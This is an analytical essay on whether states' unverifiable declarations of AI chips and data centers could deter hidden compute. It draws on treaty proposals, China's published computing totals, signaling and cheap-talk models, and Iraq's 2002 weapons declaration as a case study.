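# The Value of AI Compute Declarations That Cannot Be Verified

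## What a declaration of AI compute says and what can be checked

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has and where, made under an agreement or a binding decision. States have declared warships, missiles and chemical weapons plants. A declaration of AI compute would list the specialized chips that train and run AI systems, and the data centers that house them. If states ever agree to limit AI development, or only to monitor it, they will probably start with such lists, because it is hard to inspect or cap something nobody has recorded. For some time afterward, however, no outsider could confirm that a list was complete, and two quite different views exist of what a list is worth until then.

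Suppose a state declares that it has AI chips amounting to 1.2 million H100-equivalents at 40 named sites, and that it has no other AI chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that allows different kinds of chips to be added together. These numbers are invented, and no state has made such a declaration.

A declaration of AI compute claims that the listed chips are at the stated sites and that there are no others. Inspectors can confirm the first claim by visiting every listed site, counting the racks and checking the serial numbers against the list. No number of visits can confirm the second, because however many empty warehouses inspectors search, there could be chips in one they haven't searched. A single hidden data center would refute it, even if everything on the list is accurate.

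*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state that has an AI capability can demonstrate it, but a state that lacks one may have to hand over a great deal of evidence before anyone believes it, and even then it has a credible story rather than a proof. Honest states can also be disbelieved, as Iraq was when it declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons left.

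### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should list. If a state has 45 data centers and truthfully describes only 40, its declaration is correct but incomplete. The chips at the other five are undeclared compute, meaning compute that should be in the declaration but isn't. A state that wants to cheat would naturally choose this approach, because inspectors who visit the listed sites will find what was declared.

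Inspectors can check whether the compute at the 40 sites adds up to the declared 1.2 million. That figure is the total for the whole country only if there is no AI compute elsewhere, which inspecting those sites cannot establish.

Whether a list is complete depends on how the parties define what it should contain. They have to decide, for example, whether to count a university's rack of 20 chips, chips still in their crates, and chips that the country's companies rent in a data center abroad. Until they do, a state can leave out almost anything and maintain that its list is complete.

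A declaration is unverifiable if, when the state makes it, the other parties lack the means to confirm that it is complete. Those means can improve. Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement twice, once as if states implemented them today and once presuming five years of serious effort. The rating for rules on the computations that run in data centers goes from "no" to "yes", while the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons goes only from "very limited" to "limited". These ratings cover much more than lists of chips, so they don't forecast when a list will become checkable. They do suggest that the period in which declarations can't be verified is a matter of years, and that its length depends on how much work governments put in.

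Even then, inspectors could not be certain that there are no other sites, but they could put an upper limit on how much compute is undeclared. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of the known supply a state accounts for, the less it can be hiding. Suppose sales and factory records indicate that the invented state has 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If 1.2 million are at the 40 sites, at most 200,000 are missing, and some of those have probably burned out. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would invalidate this calculation. But governments have signed treaties without complete certainty before. The same report quotes George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who testified about a missile treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but thought that its layers of procedures were good enough.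 So the claim that there are no other sites can never be verified with certainty, though it may eventually be verified well enough for a government to decide whether to sign.

### Who proposes declarations

No treaty in force requires states to declare their AI compute. The proposals come from researchers and differ in what states would declare.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Under their draft, each state would gather every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to monitoring. Within 120 days it would submit a register of the chips' location, type and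 quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is low enough to cover a well-funded laboratory with three ordinary servers in one building.

The draft also defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The invented state's 1.2 million units come to about 1,187 exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.

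Scher and colleagues propose checking the register by having inspectors watch the chips move into the declared facilities and by letting states demand inspections of places they suspect. They think large data centers should pose little difficulty, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. But they describe it as a significant challenge to give others justified confidence that a state is not running a secret project on undeclared chips. They also considered having states declare their data centers in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but noted that a slower schedule gives states more opportunity to hide things. Their precedents include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties exchanged inventories of capital ships with their tonnage, and the START I treaty of 1991, which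 had an agreement on exchanging the coordinates of strategic arms. Naval inventories are easier to check, because a battleship is much harder to hide than a room of servers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research organization, divides the problem by use. "Declared" uses of AI compute are those a state reports, and verifiers must check that the reports are true and that the uses comply with the rules. Verifiers must also make sure that there are no undeclared uses, whether inside a known data center or in a hidden one (or a large scattered collection of chips). The invented declaration covers only where the chips are, so a state could make it honestly and still train a forbidden model at site 12.

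Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. This threshold is far higher than the 16 H100-equivalents used by Scher and colleagues, so a list that is complete by the first standard could be badly incomplete by the second. Baker and colleagues describe six methods of verification. States could use whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work soonest, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Methods that rely on security features in the chips, or on devices attached to them, could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

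Lists are useful even though the hard part is finding what they omit. Harack and colleagues explain that verification tends to start from declared sites, processes and people because there is a limited number of them and each comes with a concrete claim to test. Other efforts can then concentrate on omissions and inconsistencies. For example, an intelligence agency that finds an unfamiliar data center can use the list to check whether the country declared it, whereas without a list it would learn only that the data center exists.

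In their published statements on AI cooperation, the American and Chinese governments did not commit to declaring or limiting chips. They agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The statements commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

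### What China already publishes

On April 21, 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The ministry has since put the figure at 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, according to Zhou and Tang's report for the Xinhua news agency, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), and at 2,592 for the end of September, according to Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The United States publishes no single national figure. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, attributes this to private ownership of most of the infrastructure and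 to differing standards of measurement.

On its face, the Chinese total looks much like the invented declaration. The state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), gave the March figure in FP16, which converts to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. CGTN added that more than 80% of the capacity was in eight national hubs and that a national monitoring platform had connected about 72% of it. More than a quarter of the total was still outside the government's own platform, so even an honest ministry might have struggled to compile a full register in 120 days. By September the ministry was announcing that its monitoring had become nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

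The total is hard to prove false. The announcements don't list sites, so an analyst who discovers a data center in Inner Mongolia cannot show that the ministry left it out. They also don't break the total down by type of chip, so nobody can compare it with a particular manufacturer's sales.

The unit is also unclear, since some of the announcements specify FP16 and others give no format. According to The Star, 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 by the more demanding standard of the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The same article found that the ministry's total was more than 6,000 times the computing power that the Top500 shows for China. The two figures count different kinds of operation, and China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines to the ranking, so the gap does not show that the ministry's total is false.

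An older figure shows how much a declared total can vary when its unit is loosely defined. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 exaflops of intelligent computing. The ministry later reported growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, which implies about 789 exaflops in June 2025. A country's AI compute does not grow almost ninefold in six months, so the ministry probably changed what it counted or how it counted it.

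Estimates of chip sales support the same conclusion. At FP16, 90 exaflops is about 91,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese buyers acquired about 116,000 H800s in the year to October 2023 alone, and each H800 counts as one H100-equivalent. So if the 2024 figure was an FP16 count of all the AI chips in the country, it was almost certainly wrong. If it used a stricter format or covered only some facilities, it may have been accurate. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* describes the same problem with an earlier Chinese total of 197 exaflops. The numbers made no sense for conventional supercomputers, and an industry analyst suggested that this might be because of how an operation was defined.

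Outside estimates cannot currently verify the declared total either. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of those are chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The other 1.8 million are inside China, with roughly 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. That is close to the ministry's 1.9 million for March, but ChinaTalk converts chips using a different number format, so the comparison is rough.

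The match does not confirm the ministry's total. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips alone runs from under 200,000 to over 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The ministry has not specified in its announcements whether its total includes such chips. Even proof that 600,000 smuggled chips were running in China would not contradict its published figures, because the ministry could reply either that it had counted them or that it had never meant to.

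The ministry was reporting on an industry and had no treaty to comply with, so none of this is a criticism of it. But it shows what the ministry's total would need before it could serve as a falsifiable commitment, meaning a claim specific enough that later evidence could show it to be false, made by a party that is answerable if it is. The invented declaration comes much closer, and would come closer still if it said that on January 1 the state had no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second each, anywhere in its jurisdiction except at the 40 listed addresses. If a 41st address turned up, the state would have very little room to reinterpret that wording.

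### The two positions

Those who would ask for such a declaration before anyone can verify it rely on three premises.

1. **Specificity.** A declaration that names sites, fixes a unit and rules out anything else is a claim that one good piece of evidence can refute.
2. **Eventual exposure.** Such evidence tends to reach other states sooner or later, in a form they can act on.
3. **A costlier breach.** A state caught with hidden chips after formally denying them has plainly broken its word, and it pays more for that than a state caught with the same chips after declaring nothing.

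If all three premises hold, hiding chips becomes less worthwhile from the day the agreement is signed, years before inspectors are ready. The third premise makes a comparison with strategic ambiguity, in which a state neither confirms nor denies what it has, to keep others unsure. Nobody can catch such a state in a lie because it has made no claim about what it has.

Those who think the declaration worthless, or worse, have four premises of their own.

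4. **Cheaters lie.** A state that intends to hide chips will also sign a false list, so a signature does not tell others which states are honest.
5. **Exposure is rare or late.** Most well-hidden compute stays hidden, or comes to light only after it has served its purpose.
6. **Penalties do not follow.** Even when the evidence is good, other states argue about it, or have reasons to look away.
7. **Honest parties pay.** They reveal where their chips are, carry the cost of reporting and hold back their own development while the cheater carries on.

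Premise 4 is probably true, but it weakens the argument for declarations less than it seems to. That argument already assumes that the cheater lies, since premises 2 and 3 are about what happens after the lie. The real conflicts are between premises 2 and 5 and between premises 3 and 6.

AI is a harder case than most weapons on the first of these, because hidden chips can do their work quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of training computation their treaty prohibits. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s at a hidden site would need a little over a day. Exposing a violation within five years would be a good record for an arms inspectorate, but it might be far too late for AI if the harm comes from a single training run. If a cheater needs years of repeated runs to gain a decisive advantage, slow exposure can still interrupt those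 runs.

The second conflict is political, though it depends partly on whether a false declaration counts as a material breach under the treaty's text, meaning a violation serious enough to give the other parties a legal right to respond.

The idea could fail on premise 7 even if premises 1 to 3 were all true, because honest declarers face the drawbacks from the first day, while any benefit comes later. A rival could use the 40 addresses as a list of targets, and Harack and colleagues note that armed forces which see AI chips as a crucial part of their power will not want a rival to know where all of them are.

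## Theory: how a specific claim changes a cheater's choice

Both sides could accept the same simple model of a cheater's decision and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it.

Suppose a state can gain B by running secret AI chips, where B is the value of what the chips bring, such as military strength or a commercial lead, minus the cost of buying and hiding them. With probability p, the chips are exposed and the state suffers a loss, perhaps through sanctions or because its rivals abandon the agreement and build up their own compute. The loss is L0 if the state had declared nothing, and L1 if it had signed a declaration that it had no secret chips. If its leaders weigh the gain against the expected loss, the state hides chips when B is greater than p × L0 if it declared nothing, or p × L1 if it signed.

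Let B be 10, L0 be 15 and L1 be 60. These are invented numbers in arbitrary units, so only the pattern matters.

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss after silence | Expected loss after a false declaration | Does the state hide chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes, in both cases |
| 20% | 3 | 12 | Only if it declared nothing |
| 70% | 10.5 | 42 | No, in neither case |

At a 20% chance of exposure, the declaration deters cheating. A state gains 10 by hiding chips, and it loses an average of 3 if it stayed silent but 12 if it lied. At 2% the skeptic is right, since a liar loses an average of only 1.2 to gain 10. The break-even point for a liar is 10/60, or one in six, and below it the state signs and hides the chips anyway. Above 10/15, or two in three, even a silent state would lose more than it gains by hiding chips, so a declaration adds nothing. A declaration therefore changes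 the choice only when the chance of exposure, p, lies between B/L1 and B/L0.

The value of the hidden chips matters as much as the chance of exposure. If they were worth 30 instead of 10, the break-even chance of exposure would rise from one in six to one in two. If they were worth more than 60, even certain exposure would not deter cheating. Leaders who expect AI to decide which country dominates the next century may well put B above any penalty other states could impose.

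The declaration could also change p. Analysts can expose a cheater more easily when they have a list to compare with their findings, but a state that has signed a false list has more reason to spend money on concealment. In the example, a rise in p from 15% to 20% would change the decision, because the expected loss from lying would go from 9 to 12.

### Why a lie would cost more than silence

The effect comes entirely from the difference between L1 and L0. If the two were equal, signing would be what economists call cheap talk, a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false.

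*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener then takes an action that affects both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the speaker divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

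For example, suppose a state has anywhere from zero to 1 million hidden chips, with every number equally likely, and wants others to believe it has 100,000 fewer than it really has. An exact figure would not be credible, because everyone would expect the state to understate it. But the state can still credibly say whether it has more or less than 700,000. Others would assume the midpoint of the range it names, which is 350,000 for "less" and 850,000 for "more". A state with exactly 700,000 chips would like others to believe 600,000, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two answers. A state with any other number of chips prefers the true answer. If the state wanted others to underestimate its chips by 250,000 or more, however, nothing it said about the number would be informative.

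A state that hides chips in breach of an agreement wants others to believe it has hidden none. Its interests are almost directly opposed to theirs, so by this model they can learn nothing from its word alone. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces a good deal of formal work on diplomacy back to Sobel and Crawford, and much of that work is about what might make a government's statements more informative.

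Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a price for lying. In this version the speaker pays a cost that rises ever more steeply as the claim moves away from the truth, multiplied by a number, k, for how heavily lying costs weigh overall. If k is zero, the result is cheap talk again. As k grows without limit, speakers come close to telling the truth. Kartik gives three reasons why lying might be costly:

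- Someone may check afterward and impose a penalty, as tax authorities do with random audits.
- Falsifying evidence takes time and money.
- People may simply dislike lying.

The term p × L1 applies the logic of a tax audit to states. The other two reasons could add to it, since a false register needs false shipping papers and serial numbers, and officials who would keep a secret might be reluctant to sign a false statement.

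For k between zero and infinity, Kartik found that nearly every speaker exaggerates. Listeners expect this and correct for it, so the exaggeration does not systematically fool them. But no speaker can safely stop, because listeners would mark down an honest claim too. Speakers whose true position is already close to the most flattering one all make the most flattering claim. For AI compute, that claim is "we have no other chips". Honest states would make it, and so would states with a modest amount to hide, so no one could take it at face value even if penalties were fairly heavy.

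In Kartik's model, the penalty for a lie depends only on the truth and the claim, as if a court applied a fixed schedule of fines. But when a state lies to other states, the penalty depends on how those governments decide to respond, and they may have reasons to do little. L1 is therefore a forecast of those governments' political decisions, which a cheater can try to influence.

Political scientists call this mechanism tying one's hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with developing the idea in the 1950s, when the United States needed to convince others that it would fight for distant allies. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their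 hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to do what they said. In Fearon's model, the leader's own public imposes that penalty.

A declaration of AI compute is mostly a hand-tying signal. Compiling it takes some effort, but the large penalty falls only on a state that others catch lying. Fearon's results are encouraging for supporters of declarations. Leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

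Two differences make the results hard to carry over. A leader who threatens war and then backs down does so publicly, but a false declaration may never come to light, so the state faces a penalty only with probability p. And voters who would punish a president for an empty threat might not mind if their government had hidden chips from a rival, and some would approve. Most of L1 would therefore have to come from abroad, and part of it could be lost reputation. Trager cites work by Sartori on how the need to keep a reputation in bargaining makes threats credible. By the same logic, a government caught in a formal lie about chips would have trouble getting other governments to believe it in the next negotiation, even on another subject.

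Fearon noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model seems plausible, yet does not operate in all real cases. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, describes later evidence on costly signals as mixed, and ran experiments on how credible people find them. Signals that tied the sender's hands were more credible than free ones when the potential cost was high, but not when it was low. If governments react as Quek's subjects did, a declaration with a token penalty would be no more credible than one with no penalty.

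Quek also tested a kind of signal in which the sender pays first and can recover the cost by keeping the promise. It was the only kind that increased credibility even when the cost was low. A declaring state might send a similar signal by depositing money abroad and getting it back once inspectors confirmed its list, though the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a superpower.

### Slow exposure and fast payoffs

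The longer the chips have to stay hidden, the more likely they are to be exposed. If other states have a 5% chance of finding them each year, the chance that they find them within t years is 1 − 0.95^t. That chance is just under 10% after two years, passes the break-even point of one in six after roughly three and a half, and reaches about 40% after ten.

With the numbers used above, a liar who needs ten years of secrecy faces an expected loss of about 24, far more than the gain of 10. A liar who needs only two years faces an expected loss of just under 6, less than the gain, so they go ahead. To deter the two-year project, the others would need an almost 9% chance of detecting the lie each year.

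This is why short training runs are such a problem for the argument. A state might need months to install the chips and prepare a run that takes about a day, but hardly ten years.

This comparison assumes, however, that exposure hurts only while the project is under way. A state that finishes in two years and is caught lying in the eighth can still lose trade, allies and trust. Suppose that penalties remain possible indefinitely, that the yearly chance of exposure stays at 5%, and that leaders discount future losses by 10% a year. The expected loss is then one third of the full penalty, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) is one third. That is 20 for a state that lied in its declaration and 5 for a state that declared nothing. A gain of 10 is therefore enough to make hiding chips worthwhile for the state that declared nothing but not for the one that signed, even though exposure is slow and its leaders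 are impatient. If penalties were possible only in the first two years, the liar's expected loss would drop to about 5, and signing would not deter it.

So the deciding factor is whether a training run puts the state beyond punishment, not how fast the run is. If a secret run produces a model that is a year ahead of its rivals, other governments can still punish the state when they find out. But if it produces a decisive military advantage, L1 may be close to zero by the time anyone finds out, in which case the declaration will have achieved nothing. Also, presidents make this decision, and one with two years left in office might weigh late penalties differently from a state that expects to last for centuries.

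Cheating is also less attractive when the project is slow. If the gain of 10 arrives in ten equal yearly portions and exposure ends the project, a 5% yearly chance of exposure reduces the average gain to about 7.6, before any penalty. A cheater who has to run hidden data centers for years to stay ahead therefore has a smaller expected gain and a greater risk of being caught than one who needs a single run.

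### What others learn from a signature

Suppose others think there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding compute. If all honest states would sign a declaration, and 80% of the hiding ones would too, a signature should hardly reassure anyone. Out of 100 such states, all 70 honest ones sign, and so do 24 of the 30 that are hiding compute. Of these 94 signatories, 24 are lying, so a signature lowers the probability that a state is hiding compute only from 30% to about 26%.

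These figures illustrate premise 4, and the skeptics are right about it. Treating the signed list as evidence that the chips did not exist would be a mistake.

The list becomes useful when something later contradicts it. Suppose intelligence agencies would find an unfamiliar data center in half of the states that are hiding compute. Without declarations, they would also find one in, say, 40% of honest states, because honest states build data centers too. Finding one would raise the probability that a state is hiding compute only from 30% to 35%. With declarations, honest states have listed nearly all of their data centers, so perhaps only 5% would have an unlisted one, through a clerical mistake. Finding an unlisted data center would then raise the probability that a signatory is hiding compute from 26% to 77%. The agencies are no better at finding data centers when there are declarations,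 but there are far fewer innocent explanations for what they find.

Refusing to sign can reveal more than signing. In the example, all six states that refuse are hiding compute. This conclusion is fragile because it depends on every honest state being willing to sign. If 5% of honest states refused, the probability that a refuser was hiding compute would be 63%. If 20% refused, it would be 30%, the same as before the state refused.

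Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains when silence should count against someone, using the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Every seller with at least one apple therefore reveals the true number.

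For AI compute, the direction is reversed. A state that says it has "at most 2 million" chips should expect others to assume 2 million, and a state that gives no limit should expect them to assume the highest plausible number. On this reasoning, honest states with few chips would hurry to declare them, followed by those with slightly more, until only the states with the most chips had not declared.

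The reasoning works only for statements that someone can check afterward. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer specialist, which nobody can check because "best" has no clear meaning. China's published total of its computing power has some of the same vagueness.

Grossman also considered goods whose quality is too expensive to check, such as the workmanship of a car. The seller can still promise to pay if the car breaks down, because buyers will notice a breakdown. Buyers then become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. States could similarly agree in advance on what will happen if somebody finds a 41st site. In a treaty, this would go in the breach clause, which defines when a false or incomplete declaration counts as a violation and who decides.

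In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result about silence by modeling a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of information about a product but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is bad, so he does best to tell them everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this in effect assumes buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can verify that statement in a declaration of AI compute. Milgrom suggested studying the case where buyers don't know how much information the salesman has, but he did not pursue it.

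The inference from silence therefore applies to a state that openly refuses to declare, but not to one that signs and leaves out a site, because nobody can see the omission.

In practice a state chooses whether to sign, which the original calculation took as given. At a 20% chance of exposure, a cheater who signs and lies can expect to be 2 worse off than an honest state, while one who refuses to sign and hides chips can expect to be 7 better off, so it would refuse. The declaration changes its behavior only if refusing brings a penalty greater than 7, for example because other states stop selling it chips.

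At a 2% chance of exposure, the same pressure would lead the cheater to sign and lie. It expects to gain 9.7 by refusing and 8.8 by lying, so a penalty of just 1 for refusing would reduce the gain from refusing to 8.7 and make lying the better choice. The agreement would gain a signatory, but the amount of hidden compute would not fall. Pressing reluctant states to sign makes sense only when the chance of exposure is already high enough to deter lying.

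### When it pays to keep others unsure

Honest states might refuse to sign because they benefit from strategic ambiguity. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models when such ambiguity makes sense for weapons.

In the model, a large power decides whether to attack a small one that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons. The small power does not know what kind of leader it faces. A dove won't attack, and a hawk will attack whether or not the small power is armed. An opportunist attacks if he learns the small power is unarmed, and holds back if he thinks it is armed and has an ordinary government. Inspectors could reveal the truth perfectly and almost for free, but the small power can turn them away.

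Suppose the large power's leader has a 40% chance of being a dove, a 50% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. If everyone knows what the small power has, it faces a 60% chance of attack when unarmed, from opportunists and hawks, and a 10% chance when armed, from hawks alone, so it has a strong reason to arm. If nobody knows, some opportunists hold back for fear that the small power might be armed, which gives it part of the protection of weapons without building any. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". The large power can therefore be safer without inspections, because inspections would push the small power to arm.

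Whether ambiguity helps the large power depends on how much the weapons cost the small power, relative to their chance of success and their value in a war.

- If weapons are very expensive, the small power won't build them even if everyone can see that it is unarmed. Inspections then do no harm, and the usual case for them is correct.
- If weapons are cheap, it will very probably build them with or without inspections, so an opportunist would at least like to know the result.
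- In between, ambiguity discourages building enough to leave every type of large-power leader better off.

The small power's benefit from doubt is less certain. Doubt protects it when it is unarmed, but when it is armed, an opportunist may attack because he doesn't know about weapons that would have deterred him.

Baliga and Sjöström explain why armed and unarmed states can both prefer to say nothing about their weapons. By Grossman's reasoning, an armed state should announce its weapons, so silence would reveal which states are unarmed. But the large power also worries that the small one has a reckless government, which might pass weapons to terrorists. An announcement could look like a sign of recklessness and provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who had no such weapons by the late 1990s and feared that proving it would embolden his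 enemies; Israel, which can deter its neighbors without openly inviting sanctions; and a North Korean official who worried that the United States might act if told that his country had nuclear weapons.

A state can face both dangers at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a state with one rival inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to strike first at a country that is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity is a stable choice in the model depends on how hawkish the rivals are and how accurate their intelligence is, and more accurate intelligence leaves less ambiguity to protect.

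Some of this carries over to AI. A country with few chips might fear that rivals would press their advantage if they knew, and a country with many might fear sabotage or tighter export controls. Making the weaker country publish its total could lead it to buy more chips, just as inspections lead the small power to arm. But an unverifiable declaration removes less doubt than Baliga and Sjöström's perfect inspectors do, because others still couldn't be sure of the maximum. A weak country could sign honestly and keep some of the protection that doubt provides, though it would certainly give up the secrecy of its addresses.

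*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts that China will probably obscure how many chips its factories can make and how many of them work, so that the United States cannot judge its weaknesses. The analysis says China may also hide its strengths by installing large clusters of chips at aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where the power consumption would look normal. The United States might then learn of major advances only one or two years later. CSIS also suggests that published targets could be misdirection, and that a goal of 300 exaflops for 2025 may have been "a calculated feint", large enough to show ambition and too small to cause alarm. Chinese totals have since gone far beyond 300 exaflops, but the units are in doubt, so it is hard to tell whether the goal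 was misleadingly low or counted something else.

This is a forecast written from the imagined position of a Chinese planner, and CSIS offers no evidence that anyone has disguised a data center as a smelter. The scenario does show what a specific declaration would change. Today a government can hide a cluster in a smelter and publish a large round total without contradicting itself. Under an agreement that required a list of sites, it would have to list the smelter, sign a false list or refuse to sign.

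CSIS also argues that national totals are a poor guide to the danger, which depends on whether a country can bring together enough chips for one laboratory to compete. If that is right, a declaration should give the size and location of each cluster. A state could then conceal a dangerous project only by making a false statement about a particular place.

### The missing numbers

A theorist can predict what a cheater will do given values for p, B, L0 and L1, but none of these models provides those values. The prediction is very sensitive to the chance of exposure and to how much more a liar loses than a state that kept silent.

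If L1 were 20 instead of 60, the declaration would matter only when the chance of exposure was between one in two and two in three. That range is so narrow that the declaration would hardly be worth the trouble. To deter a cheater with 10 to gain, L1 would have to be above 200 if the chance of exposure were 5%, and above 1,000 if it were 1%. Governments seem very unlikely to impose a penalty a hundred times the gain on a major power that makes much of what they buy.

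The cheater also acts on its own estimates of these figures, which may be wrong. A government that overestimates foreign intelligence may be deterred when it could have lied safely, and one that is too sure of its secrecy will lie even when the odds are against it. Other states can influence these beliefs by showing what they can detect, but this may teach the cheater how to hide. Announcing a large L1 is not enough, because they have to convince the cheater that they will still want to impose it years later, when there may be a new government, a trade deal to protect, or a war elsewhere.

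## A single case in depth: Iraq's declaration of December 2002

In December 2002 Iraq declared to the United Nations that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could confirm this at the time, because inspectors had only just returned after four years away. The UN Security Council had already decided that lying in the declaration would be a violation, so Iraq's claim was roughly the kind that supporters of declarations want from states with AI chips. Within two years, American and British specialists had searched the occupied country and established that Iraq's main claim was true.

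### From Resolution 1441 to the invasion

Iraq's duty to declare its weapons dated from April 1991, when the Security Council set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometers, and economic sanctions would stay until the Council was satisfied. Over the next decade Iraq delivered at least eight declarations that it called full and complete. Inspectors told The New York Times (2002) that each had left out entire banned programs. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

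The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on November 8, 2002. The full text is in the United Nations press release *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The Council found that Iraq was already in material breach of earlier resolutions, offered it "a final opportunity to comply", and gave it 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". The declaration had to cover every weapons program, with precise locations, and any chemical, biological or nuclear work that Iraq claimed was peaceful. Hans Blix, the head of the UN's new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, thought that Iraq might have trouble describing its large petrochemical industry within the 30 days, according to an editor's note in an annotated copy of the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002).

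Most of the dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, a chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 8, 2002 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 1441 |
| November 27 | Inspections resume |
| December 7 | Iraq hands over its declaration, about 12,000 pages long |
| December 19 | The chief inspectors brief the Council, and the United States alleges a material breach |
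| February 5, 2003 | The United States presents its intelligence to the Council |
| February 24 | The United States, Britain and Spain propose a second resolution |
| March 17 | The United States decides not to seek a vote on it |
| March 19 | The invasion begins |

Iraq stated in the declaration that it had no weapons of mass destruction when the inspectors left in 1998, and that it had not designed, bought, made or stored any since. Blix told the Council on December 19 that UNMOVIC could not confirm this and had no evidence to disprove it. The Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002) includes his briefing. The declaration's section on biological weapons was essentially a rearranged 1997 version, and the chemical and missile sections drew heavily on documents from 1996. "A declaration cannot, if it stands alone, create confidence", Blix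 explained, because inspectors also need documents, witnesses or physical remains.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was somewhat more positive about the nuclear section. In the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, he reported that Iraq's account of its work before 1998 matched the agency's own findings. The open question was whether anything had changed since then.

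On the same day, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, accused Iraq of "material omissions" that amounted to "another material breach". Blix and Powell described many of the same gaps, but Blix concluded that he didn't know whether Iraq had weapons, while Powell saw the gaps as evidence that it did. The White House's *Global Message* (2002), issued a day later, put the burden of proof on Iraq: "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise."

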